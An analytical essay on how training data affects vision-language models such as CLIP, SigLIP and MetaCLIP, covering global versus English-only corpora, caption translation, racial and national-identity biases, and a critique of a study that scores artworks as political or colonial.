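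Pouget and colleagues also introduced a test called geo-localisation. They froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict a photo's country or region from its embedding, using at most 25 example photos per place. On GeoDE, the classifier identified the right country 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder, compared with 37.1% with the global encoder and 36.5% with the translated one. Global data helped about equally with and without translation, because this test doesn't use the text encoder.

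Geo-localisation therefore shows that the image encoder itself had learned different features, such as regional styles of building or cookware, but not that the model can name them. An encoder that separates Nigerian from Norwegian photos more reliably makes it easier for a text encoder to attach the right names to each country's buildings, but also to attach insults to photos of its people.

A multilingual test does not necessarily measure knowledge of many cultures. Crossmodal-3600 has 100 pictures for each of 36 languages, with captions by native speakers. Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of model when they used its English captions or English translations of the captions in other languages. Many of the pictures from outside the West look like tourist photos, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

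### A short round of English at the end

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on global data first and finishing with English. When they used English captions for the last sixth of training, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, level with the English-only model, and landmark accuracy was 45.9%. They accurately describe this as better cultural understanding without a sacrifice on standard tests, but the model kept only about a third of the gain in landmark accuracy from global data.

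Mixing the data gave a better balance. A model trained throughout on equal parts of English and translated global data scored 48.3% on landmarks and 69.7% on ImageNet, keeping four-fifths of the gain on landmarks while losing 0.7 points on ImageNet. However, mixing requires training a new model, which costs more than 12 times as much as briefly training an existing one further.

The reverse order worked less well. A model that began with English data and spent the last third of training on translated global data matched the fully global model on landmarks, at 49.2%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.4%. Developers can therefore add knowledge of the world's landmarks to an English-only model later, but they lose about as much ImageNet accuracy as they would by using global data from the start.

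### Translating captions in both directions

Japanese captions usually differ from English ones in subject as well as language. If a model trained on Japanese captions does badly on a test with English labels, it may have learned too little English or seen too few pictures of what the test covers. Similarly, a filter trained mostly on English may reject a Japanese image-caption pair because of its language or its subject. Translating every caption into English before filtering removes most of the language difference but leaves the differences in pictures and subjects.

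In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) translated the captions of 128 million raw image-text pairs from DataComp into English. They then scored the pairs with a public version of Apple's filter and trained small CLIP models on the highest-scoring pairs. Without translation, the filter kept mostly English captions, but after translation, most of the pairs it kept had captions originally in other languages.

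| Training data | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|
| English captions only, filtered | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| All original captions, filtered | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same pictures, captions then translated | 30.4% | 66.8% |
| All captions translated, then filtered | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Original and translated selections together | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translating the captions of pictures the filter had already chosen made the model worse (third row), probably because machine translation garbles the short, ungrammatical phrases common in alt text. The improvement in the fourth row must therefore come from the new selection, which shared only about two-thirds of its pictures with the old one. In a separate comparison that kept the top 30% of pairs each time, translation raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 for photos from Africa, the largest gain of any region.

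The improvement for Africa is surprising because African languages account for very little of the data. But Africa was also the region with the lowest accuracy, so it had the most room to improve, and European or Asian pictures may have helped just by being less like American ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the picture could tell whether its caption was originally in English with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For instance, a stove in a picture with a non-English caption often looks quite different from one in a picture with an English caption.

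Foreign data improved ImageNet accuracy in this experiment but lowered it in Pouget and colleagues'. The amount of English data may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' best English-only selection had just 16 million pairs, which the model saw about eight times each, so new pictures were valuable. WebLI has billions of English pairs, and foreign pairs replaced English ones that the model could still learn from.

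Translating English captions into another language changes the language but keeps the Western content. In *WAON* (2025), Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues tested this with Japanese. WAON is a corpus of 155 million pairs with captions from Japanese web pages. They compared it with two parts of Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version of LAION-5B: pairs with captions originally in Japanese, and pairs with English captions that a language model had translated into Japanese. They filtered all three datasets the same way, took 10 million pairs from each, and used them to train SigLIP 2 and OpenAI's CLIP further. All test labels were in Japanese.

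| Further training | SigLIP 2: Japanese culture | SigLIP 2: ImageNet | OpenAI's CLIP: Japanese culture | OpenAI's CLIP: ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 48.1% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| WAON | 91.6% | 47.9% | 70.2% | 23.2% |
| Re-LAION, originally Japanese | 90.6% | 46.3% | 65.2% | 19.7% |
| Re-LAION, translated from English | 85.7% | 49.5% | 40.1% | 29.0% |

The culture test has 374 categories, such as Shiba Inu and Tokyo Tower. Training on translated captions made SigLIP 2 worse at this test but better at ImageNet, so the captions weren't too garbled to learn from. But they rarely mention Japanese things. The typical category name appeared in 67 of the 10 million translated captions, compared with 608 in WAON and 820 in the originally Japanese part of Re-LAION.

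Sugiura and colleagues made both WAON and the test, so the test could favor their corpus. But training on the Japanese captions from Re-LAION worked almost as well, and native and translated data ranked in the same order on another group's test. The low starting scores of OpenAI's CLIP mostly reflect its inability to process Japanese labels, so they are a poor measure of how well it recognizes Japanese objects. The study covers one culture, and it measures only recognition, so it can't show which groups Japanese captions associate with crime.

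### Does the loss on Western tests persist at scale?

With larger corpora, developers might not have to choose between Western and global accuracy. Wang and colleagues at Google collected 100 billion image-text pairs in all languages and compared them with random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the pairs in the smaller corpora were repeated many times.

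Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion different pairs hardly changed scores on the standard Western tests. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.1% on ImageNet and fell from 58.0% to 57.5% at finding captions for COCO photos. Scores on the cultural diversity tests improved significantly as a group, but mostly because of geo-localisation, where accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 40.9% to 46.3%. Accuracy at naming objects in Dollar Street rose by only 1.2 points and at naming landmarks by 1.3, not much more than the gain on ImageNet.

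Rare languages benefited more from the larger corpus than common ones did. Seven of the languages tested, including Hindi, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of the data. When Wang and colleagues raised each language's share to 1%, results improved for those languages and on the cultural tests but got slightly worse for the common languages.

The tenfold increase in data improved cultural knowledge but did not weaken gender stereotypes, as expected if the two are distinct. The largest model associated a random ImageNet picture with "male" rather than "female" 85.0% of the time with 10 billion pairs and 86.6% with 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations did not weaken either. Wang and colleagues did not test stereotypes about nationalities.

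They conclude that more data narrows gaps in accuracy between groups. The gap between world regions in GeoDE shrank for all three model sizes, but the claim is doubtful for income. The gap between rich and poor homes fell from 33.0 to 32.1 points in the largest model and from 29.9 to 29.0 in the smallest, but rose from 29.8 to 30.4 in the middle one.

All of Wang and colleagues' main models used multilingual data, so we can't tell from them how an English-only model of the same size would have done. Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) makes that comparison. Meta's researchers extended the word lists behind MetaCLIP to 329 languages and set a separate cap on common words for each language. The table shows the results for their largest encoder, ViT-H/14.

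| Training data | Pairs seen | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% | 37.2% |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% | 37.9% |
| Non-English only | 17 billion | 71.4% | 68.6% | 35.7% |

A model trained on worldwide data scored 0.9 points lower on ImageNet than one trained for the same length on English-only data. The gap disappeared when Meta FAIR trained the worldwide model 2.3 times as long. English makes up 44% of the worldwide data, so the longer run included about as many English pairs as the English-only run, plus the pairs in other languages. A smaller encoder, ViT-L/14, lost 0.7 points even with the longer training, and Meta FAIR concludes that it was too small to learn from both English and non-English data.

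The loss on Western tests is therefore avoidable, but only with a large model and more than twice the training. Meta FAIR did not report results for an English-only model trained for 29 billion pairs, so such a model might have gained as much or more from the extra training. For most purposes the loss seems small compared with the gain, since even the shorter worldwide run gained 13 points on landmarks and lost less than one point on ImageNet.

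Household objects hardly improved, here or in Pouget and colleagues' experiment. Landmarks probably improved more because they have proper names, which local captions supply. A cooking fire in a poor home needs no rare name, but few websites publish captioned photos of one. Meta FAIR's claim that worldwide data "fixes" the Western bias of English data is fair for landmarks but exaggerated for the rest.

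Users who don't write in a major language also benefit less. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that MetaCLIP 2 ranked the right caption first for 79.8% of pictures when the captions were in common languages, 44.1% in five rarer ones and 22.1% in Swahili. The researchers then replaced the text encoder's internal state at the end of each caption, a few layers before the output, with the state from a matching English caption. This raised accuracy in the five languages to 73.4%, while using the state from a random English caption lowered it to below 10%. The image encoder had evidently learned enough about these pictures, and the failure was in processing the text.

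A larger encoder may not fix this. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared the parts of a street scene that a model picks out for the same prompt in English and in another language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was lower for rare languages than for common ones by 0.114 with the smaller of two models and by 0.143 with the larger. The two models differ in more than size, so this is only weak evidence that size widens the gap.

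### Who counts as American

The question of which country a picture comes from has a right answer for a landmark but not for a face, even though people of different ancestry are unevenly spread around the world. Knowledge and stereotype are hardest to separate with faces, because a model that has learned where people live can use that knowledge to misjudge an individual.

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested three models trained on English captions: OpenAI's CLIP, SLIP (trained on 15 million Flickr photos) and BLIP (trained on 129 million image-text pairs, most of them from LAION-400M). They used the portraits in the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States. With an embedding association test, they compared how close the portraits lie to words such as "we", "our" and "us", and to words such as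 "they", "them" and "others". A positive effect size $d$ means that portraits of White people lie closer to the "we" words.

| Model | White and Asian | White and Black | White and Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.46 | -0.01 | 0.45 |
| SLIP | 0.64 | 0.49 | -0.49 |
| BLIP | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Only the difference between White and Asian people appears in all three models. The test, which Wolfe and Caliskan adapted from a psychological study of how Americans think about national identity, also doesn't include the word "American". They tested that word in systems built on the models. When they asked a question-answering version of BLIP whether each person was American, it answered yes for 97% of White people, 68% of Black people, 61% of Latino people and 3% of Asian people. When they asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers. An image generator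 guided by CLIP made the foreheads in portraits of Black people 35% brighter when given the prompt "an American person".

The same models' associations also reflected where the four groups live in the United States. Wolfe and Caliskan took equal numbers of portraits from each group, ranked them for each state by closeness to "a photo of someone who lives in" that state, and counted how many from each group were in the top quarter. For CLIP, the share of Black people in the top quarter correlated at 0.90 with their share of the state's population. The combined fit for all four groups was closest for CLIP, which had the most training data, and loosest for SLIP, which had the least.

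Asian and Black people appeared more often in these results than in the census, and White people less often. Wolfe and Caliskan take this as a sign that the models reflect attitudes as well as population figures. But each group made up a quarter of the portraits, so a model that ranked them at random would also return more Asian people and fewer White people than the census. The over-representation could simply mean that the associations with states are weak.

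Adding global data could strengthen or weaken the association between "American" and White faces. Suppose an English corpus has 800 portraits of White people and 100 of Asian people, and the word "American" appears in 160 captions of the first group and 5 of the second. The rates are 20% and 5%, a ratio of 4. A developer then adds 800 portraits of White people from Europe and Latin America and 900 of Asian people from Asia, none with "American" in the caption. The rates fall to 10% and 0.5%, and the ratio rises to 20. The new corpus gives a more complete picture of where people live, but a model trained on it would be more likely to treat an Asian American as a foreigner. If nearly all the added portraits showed White people, the ratio would fall.

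No published study seems to have repeated Wolfe and Caliskan's tests on a model trained with global data. The closest study is *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) by Madasu, Lal and Howard, who matched FairFace portraits to countries with OpenCLIP, BLIP-2 and two other models. BLIP-2 matched 67% of White faces to the United States and 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. But the researchers used a different list of countries for each race, and the list for East Asian faces doesn't include the United States, so even an unbiased model couldn't have matched an East Asian face to it.

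Madasu and colleagues also added traits to the prompts, as in "a talented person from Kenya", and report that the models associate certain countries with crime and danger. Their tables show that the same countries often also rank first for good traits. BLIP-2 matched 98.4% of Middle Eastern faces to Jordan when the trait was "dangerous" and 98.6% when it was "honest". These similar percentages suggest that the model strongly links those faces to Jordan, but they are weak evidence that it associates Jordan with danger.

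*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) audits three multilingual versions of CLIP for bias in ten languages, using words for crime and negative traits, but does not cover national identity. Such models typically gain other languages through a new or retrained text encoder rather than through images collected worldwide. Meta's ViT-H/14 models would be a better test because they share a design and differ mainly in whether their captions were English, non-English or both. Researchers could run the original "we" and "they" test on these models and add "American" alongside the names of other countries, using the same list for every face.

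## Which artworks a model calls political or colonial

A photo of a president at a rally is plainly about politics, but people may disagree about whether a Vermeer interior or an African mask is political, because that depends on how they interpret the work. A model's associations with politicians, parties and protest are therefore a separate subject from the political meaning it assigns to pictures in general.

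Few studies have compared how training corpora affect a model's associations with party politics. *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (Boisnard, 2026) found very large differences in how three models classify artworks as political or apolitical, but many of these differences depend on the cutoff chosen between the two categories.

### Politicians, parties and protest

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for the pictures that most strongly activated individual neurons in the image encoders of four of OpenAI's CLIP models. Donald Trump was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every model. The Trump neuron responded to photos and caricatures of him and to "Make America Great Again" hats, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence.

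To study this neuron, the researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand. Over 90% of the pictures that raised its response more than 30 standard deviations above zero related to Trump. Rainbow flags and photos of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed the response well below zero. Only four of the labelled pictures concerned Black or gay rights, so the researchers found 20 more through Google searches. These reliably produced responses roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

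The neuron links a politician with his allies, his slogans and the causes people see as opposing him, but it doesn't show whether the model associates him more with praise or with blame. Goh and colleagues think the date of the corpus mattered. OpenAI collected its data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton. They studied only OpenAI's models, so they could not compare corpora.

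Hamidieh and colleagues included 24 political words, such as "democrat", "republican" and "socialist", in their test of FairFace portraits. In the large OpenCLIP model, the political word most strongly associated with White people was "globalist" (effect size 0.76). For Latino people it was "socialist" (0.36), and for East Asian people "authoritarian" (0.31). The highest score for Black people was -0.07, for "populist", so every political word was more strongly associated with the other portraits. The test shows which faces a model matches with a political label, not how it portrays the parties. The models differed in their encoders as well as their corpora.

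In their summary of research on bias in CLIP, Girrbach and colleagues list gender, race, age, occupation and religion as the main topics, but not party politics. Political scientists mostly use such models as tools. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), for example, used CLIP to find split-screen shots of two US legislators in news footage. A frame counted as a split screen if CLIP gave it a probability above 0.70, a threshold fixed beforehand, and anyone can check the result by looking at the frame.

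An image encoder can also help predict ideology without having any political associations of its own. *Exploiting the Right* (2022) averaged the embeddings of the images each member of Congress had shared, then fitted a regression to predict a standard score of the member's ideology. The fit was close ($R^2$ = 0.885). But the regression learned the connection from the legislators' scores, so the result shows that conservatives and liberals post different pictures, not that the encoder places any of those pictures near the word "conservative".

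No published study seems to compare the party-political associations of models trained on different corpora.

### Scoring 301 artworks

Boisnard assembled 301 works from the 15th to the 20th century (one of his charts shows 303), mostly Western but including African masks. He compared OpenAI's CLIP, an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and SigLIP, which Google trained on WebLI. The first two both use a ViT-L/14 encoder.

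He placed each work on a semantic axis, the direction between two opposed phrases in embedding space. For the phrases "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged", the score of an image $x$ is

$$s(x)=\cos(x,\text{political engaged})-\cos(x,\text{apolitical neutral})$$

One of the masks has a cosine of 0.124 with "political engaged" and 0.152 with "apolitical neutral" in OpenAI's CLIP, so its score is -0.028. Boisnard counts a work as politically engaged if its score is above zero. The table gives the share of works on one side of zero for this axis and five others.

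| Side of the axis | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically engaged (rather than apolitical) | 33.3% | 4% | 59.4% |
| Colonial and exotic (rather than aesthetic and formal) | 69.6% | 81.8% | 9.2% |
| Subversive (rather than canonical) | 74.9% | 72.3% | 85.8% |
| Violence and trauma (rather than ideal body) | 87.8% | 59.7% | – |
| Human body or face (rather than building or landscape) | 59.7% | 52.1% | 6.9% |
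| Bright (rather than dark) | 97.7% | – | 77.2% |

The models also differ in which works they score as most political. In OpenAI's CLIP, the highest-scoring works are a group portrait by the German Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, a neon work by Joseph Kosuth and a photograph by Larry Clark, who is known for pictures of drug use and youth. All 15 African masks score below zero. In OpenCLIP, a self-portrait by Egon Schiele ranks first and a work by Michelangelo last. In SigLIP, African masks take four of the top ten places, including the first two.

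On another axis, from order and harmony to domination and power, the three models each place about 70% to 77% of works on the side of order. But their scores differ for Vermeer's *The Music Lesson*. SigLIP gives it +0.026, toward domination, while the other two give it -0.066 and -0.083, toward order.

### Training sets as archives

Boisnard explains these differences with ideas from philosophy and art theory. He borrows the idea of an archive from Michel Foucault, who used the word mainly for the set of rules that determine what people can say in a given period, rather than for a store of documents. Boisnard considers a training corpus a "quasi-archive". The regularities and gaps in its captions determine which connections are likely, although a model can also produce statements that appear nowhere in the corpus. Political categories can therefore form in a model without anyone putting them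 there, a process he calls "computational latent politicization".

Boisnard calls the result "emergent bias" and distinguishes it from statistical and normative bias. Statistical bias is a deviation from a reference distribution, as when a corpus has too few pictures of a group, and normative bias is a deviation from an ethical or political standard. Neither fits the political reading of a Vermeer, because there is no correct share of political Vermeers and no agreed standard. He concludes that researchers can detect emergent bias only by comparing models.

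He then describes three ways of seeing. OpenAI's CLIP has an institutional one, which follows the hierarchies of Western museums and links politics with the avant-garde. OpenCLIP's is "entropic" and consists of accidental associations from the web. SigLIP's is "semiotic" and applies the vocabulary of contemporary critical theory to art. He suggests, for instance, that SigLIP's score for *The Music Lesson* reflects critical writing about middle-class homes as places where men held power over women.

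The idea of an archive fits other researchers' findings about gender, where the captions predict much of a model's associations. However, Boisnard's account of emergent bias is not entirely consistent. He says this bias can't be traced directly to the distribution of the data, yet he explains the result for African masks by what their captions probably contained. He also writes that correcting this bias would require a different architecture, although Google's researchers weakened associations between gender and occupations by changing only the data.

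In their conference talk *Vector Media*, Impett and Offert (2025) call the path from training data to a trained model "messy and indirect", which is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a corpus contains from how a model behaves. Boisnard partly agrees, since he attributes the models' behaviour to their training objectives and architecture as well as their data.

### The cut at zero

The percentages in the table depend on treating zero as the boundary between political and apolitical. Adding the same number to every score can completely change the percentages without changing the order of the works, as five made-up scores show.

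| Change to every score | Scores | Share above zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.05, -0.03, -0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 40% |
| Add 0.04 | -0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | 80% |
| Subtract 0.03 | -0.08, -0.06, -0.04, -0.02, -0.01 | 0% |

A shift like this can easily arise in practice. Write $v$ for the embedding of a work, $\bar v$ for the average over all the works, and $t_E$ and $t_A$ for the embeddings of the two phrases. With the embeddings of the works and phrases scaled to length 1, the score splits into two parts:

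$$s=\bar v\cdot(t_E-t_A)+(v-\bar v)\cdot(t_E-t_A)$$

The first part is the same for every work, so only the second distinguishes one work from another. The first part depends on which phrase lies closer to the collection as a whole, which can change with small differences in wording.

Goh and colleagues had a related problem when they fed CLIP pictures of printed words. "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mainly because CLIP represents any two pictures of black text on white similarly. They therefore subtracted the average over 10,000 words. After this correction, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, and "Muslims" was still the closest word to "Terrorist" among those that don't contain "terror".

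OpenCLIP's scores on the political axis seem to contain such a shift. They range from -0.146 to +0.019, with a midpoint of -0.064, while the other two models' scores are nearly centred on zero (-0.032 to +0.027 for OpenAI's CLIP and -0.039 to +0.052 for SigLIP). Adding 0.064 to every OpenCLIP score would centre that range too, and probably far more than 4% of the works would then count as engaged. The range alone can't prove that a shift caused the low figure, but it makes 4% a poor measure of how political the model's associations with art are.

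The brightness axis is a useful check because people can see whether a painting is dark. In OpenAI's CLIP, 97.7% of the works fall on the bright side and only about seven on the dark side, although the collection includes Rembrandt and Georges de La Tour, who painted candlelit scenes. A score of zero evidently doesn't mean medium brightness. In SigLIP, only 6.9% of the works fall on the side of the human body, although the collection has many portraits and nudes. Boisnard sees this as a bias against the distorted bodies of modern art. The order of the works partly supports this, since naturalistic nudes score highest, but a poorly chosen pair of phrases ("building-landscape" and "human body-face") would explain the low total more simply.

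A museum that tagged these 301 works using OpenCLIP and exactly these two political phrases would label about 12 of them as engaged. With slightly different phrases, it might label 150.

### Spread and incoherence

Boisnard also finds that scores vary most for OpenCLIP, with an average standard deviation across his axes of 0.044, compared with 0.024 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.014 for SigLIP. He concludes that OpenCLIP is the most unstable model, which he attributes to its uncurated web data, and that SigLIP is the most coherent.

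A larger spread may just mean that a model's cosines cover a wider range. Multiplying the five made-up scores by three raises their standard deviation from 0.026 to 0.077, about the same ratio as between the standard deviations of SigLIP and OpenCLIP, but doesn't change the order of the works or the share above zero. Even OpenAI's models differ in the range of their cosines, as the different thresholds for CLIP filtering show. SigLIP also learned its scale with a different loss from OpenCLIP's.

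The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary from one work to another, which is not in itself a defect in a model meant to tell pictures apart. A model that gave all 301 works the same score would have a standard deviation of zero and count as perfectly coherent by this measure. To measure instability, a researcher would have to score the same works again with reworded phrases or different photographs and see whether their order changed. Boisnard did not do this, so his results don't show that web-scraped data makes a model incoherent.

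### The African masks

The result for African masks does hold if the scores are rescaled or shifted by a constant. In OpenAI's CLIP, about 100 works score above zero and none of the 15 masks do, so a third of the collection ranks above every mask. One mask has the fourth-lowest score. In SigLIP, masks rank first, second, fourth and ninth. In a random order, the top ten would include at least one mask only about 40% of the time and would be very unlikely to include four.

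However, a model probably represents the 15 photographs similarly, so they are far from 15 independent pieces of evidence. Boisnard lists only the top and bottom works for SigLIP. The positions of the other 11 masks are not in his lists, but anyone can look them up in the raw data he has published.

He suggests that WebLI's captions describe African art in terms of colonialism, resistance and identity, and Western art in terms of style and technique. This is plausible, but outsiders can't read the captions to check. It also fits poorly with his explanation for SigLIP's low figure on the colonial axis (9.2%), which he attributes to a shortage of postcolonial criticism in WebLI. Both explanations could be true if the masks are among the 28 or so works on the colonial side, but he doesn't report whether they are.

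The scores for these words may also reflect something other than politics. "Neutral" can describe a blank expression or a dull colour, and "engaged" can describe a couple. SigLIP's ten most "engaged" works include a Picasso bouquet, masks and a painting of the apocalypse by Ludwig Meidner, which share bold shapes more obviously than political content. Masks are also carved objects, usually photographed on their own, and the type of object strongly affected the scores of museum pieces in the audit of LAION's aesthetic predictor. Comparing the African masks with European ones in similar photographs would help separate these explanations.

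Even if the difference is political, the training data may not have caused it, because SigLIP also differs from the other two models in its loss. The loss could matter, since OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, which share a loss and a type of encoder, have more similar top tens. Both include works by Kirchner, Clark and the Italian Futurist Luigi Russolo, while SigLIP's top ten shares only Russolo with them. If the contrast between curated and scraped data were decisive, the top tens of OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP should differ greatly. They may also be more similar because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to filter its data.

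The models also still disagree about *The Music Lesson*, though less strongly. In each model, only 23% to 30% of the works fall on the side of domination. SigLIP places the painting in this group and the other two models do not, so its rank must differ between them. The size of that difference is unclear, and one painting is too little evidence that SigLIP has absorbed feminist criticism.

Boisnard also examines Picasso, whose Cubist works drew on African masks. In SigLIP's embedding space, he sees a pull from Picasso's works toward the masks but none in the other direction, and takes this as a sign that the model favors Picasso's place in art history. Any tight cluster of similar pictures would produce this asymmetry in lists of nearest neighbours, even though cosine similarity is the same in both directions. If 15 masks closely resemble one another, the nearest neighbours of a mask will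 be other masks, while those of a Cubist portrait may well include several masks.

### Who decides what is political

Boisnard discusses how people's judgements of the 301 works would vary, but he did not ask anyone to rate them. Someone who doesn't know the history of Futurism, for example, would probably see Russolo's paintings as modern art and miss their political side. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether SigLIP associates art with politics more than people do or OpenCLIP does so less.

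A single average rating of an image would hide differences between groups of viewers. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) used about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults to train a classifier that predicts how different groups will judge the same picture. She then applied it to a collection of protest photos that earlier annotators had scored for violence. The classifier predicted that Republicans would view the images with higher violence scores more favorably than Democrats would.

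Sirotkina studied how favorably people view a picture. People may agree more about whether a picture is political, but art historians and casual visitors would probably still differ over a Vermeer. A useful baseline would therefore record the range of people's answers, and a model would be unusual only if its ranking differed from people's rankings more than their rankings differed from each other.

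Boisnard concedes that 301 works are too few for firm generalisations, that he chose them by his own criteria, and that his maps of the embedding space distort large distances. He also acknowledges that he didn't measure how much his axes overlap and can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

He also accepts that his choice of words reflects his own assumptions, and that other words would probably give other results. He says this would further confirm his thesis that closeness in an embedding space has no fixed meaning. But it would also weaken his claim that each model has its own culture. If rewording the phrases changes one model's ranking as much as switching to another model does, we can learn little about the models' corpora from the differences between their rankings.

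### Naked and nude

Boisnard builds on *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023), in which Impett and Offert argue that art historians can't study pictures with a model like CLIP without also studying the model. A search for "rhythm" in the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York, for instance, returns sheet music, album covers, audio equipment and abstract patterns. The results depend on what the museum owns and on what CLIP has learned to associate with the word.

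In their first experiment, Impett and Offert collected 10,000 Google Street View images from across Paris and measured how close CLIP placed each one to the text "A photo of Paris". Landmarks and the grand boulevards in the centre scored highest, and the outskirts scored much lower. The places closest to "Los Angeles" were on the outskirts. Every picture was of Paris, so the differences show which parts of the city CLIP associates with its name. Impett and Offert connect these differences with tourism and national identity. Comparing places with one another is safer than reporting a percentage of "Parisian" pictures, which would require a cut-off.

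In their second experiment, Impett and Offert measured how close 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago were to "naked" and to "nude", two words that art historians have long contrasted. The critic Kenneth Clark associated nakedness with embarrassment and the nude with a confident, balanced body. John Berger later argued that a naked body becomes a nude when someone looks at it as an object. When Impett and Offert plotted the two measurements against each other, most pictures lay near a diagonal line, since those close to one word were also close to the other.

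In Impett and Offert's comparison, a reclining odalisque by Jules Joseph Lefebvre was more "nude", while Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)* and most classical male sculptures were more "naked". The result for the sculptures is surprising because Clark considered some of this tradition among the finest nudes in art. A photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso by Alfred Stieglitz scored highest on both words. Impett and Offert infer that CLIP's concept of the nude depends on medium as well as gender.

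A plot with two axes shows whether a work has a low score because it is close to "apolitical neutral" or because it is far from "political engaged", which Boisnard's single score doesn't show. The labels still depend partly on where the dividing line is, though. If all the pictures moved closer to "nude" by the same amount, more of them would lie on that side of a fixed diagonal. The odalisque would still be more "nude" than the Hodler relative to "naked", so comparisons between works are again more reliable than the label for any one of them.

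Impett and Offert present both experiments as suggestions for further work. They don't compare models, so their results don't show whether a model trained on another corpus would distinguish naked from nude differently. Boisnard improves on this by comparing several models, though his percentages are hard to interpret.

### A test that could isolate the corpus

A better test would change only the corpus and keep the architecture, loss and length of training the same. Comparing ViT-L/14 models trained on LAION-400M with ones trained on Meta's reconstruction of OpenAI's corpus would be a good start, because the two corpora are about the same size. At least two training runs per corpus would show how much the rankings vary by chance. Training the same encoder with SigLIP's loss on one of these corpora would show how much the loss contributes. Only Google can run the test on WebLI, but it has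 already trained SigLIP models that differ only in the version of WebLI used, and scoring artworks with them would take little extra work.

Each axis would need dozens of phrasings, such as "a painting that protests against injustice" at one end and "a decorative still life" at the other, and the researchers should choose them before seeing any results. To weed out poor phrasings, they could use the method of Hamidieh and colleagues, who compare how well a caption matches a set of images with how well 10,000 common English words match it. This would reveal phrases that hardly fit artworks.

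The scores should depend only on the order of the works. For a set $M$ of $m$ masks and a set $O$ of $n$ other works, one such measure is the share of all mask-and-other pairs in which the mask has the higher score:

$$A=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{j\in O}\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. When $A$ is 0.5, masks rank no higher or lower than other works. Suppose the works at -0.01 and 0.02 in the five made-up scores are masks. The first outranks two of the three other works and the second outranks all three, so $A$ is 5/6, or 0.83. It would stay the same if every score rose by 0.04 or tripled. For OpenAI's CLIP, Boisnard's figures imply that $A$ is at most 0.65, since about 100 of the 286 other works outrank every mask.

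If $A$ varied more between corpora than between phrasings or repeated training runs, the difference would come from the corpus. With LAION, researchers could then test the idea of the archive directly by counting how often captions of African masks mention colonialism or resistance and comparing them with captions of European sculpture. They could also remove the mask captions that mention these themes, retrain the model and see whether the masks move down the ranking.
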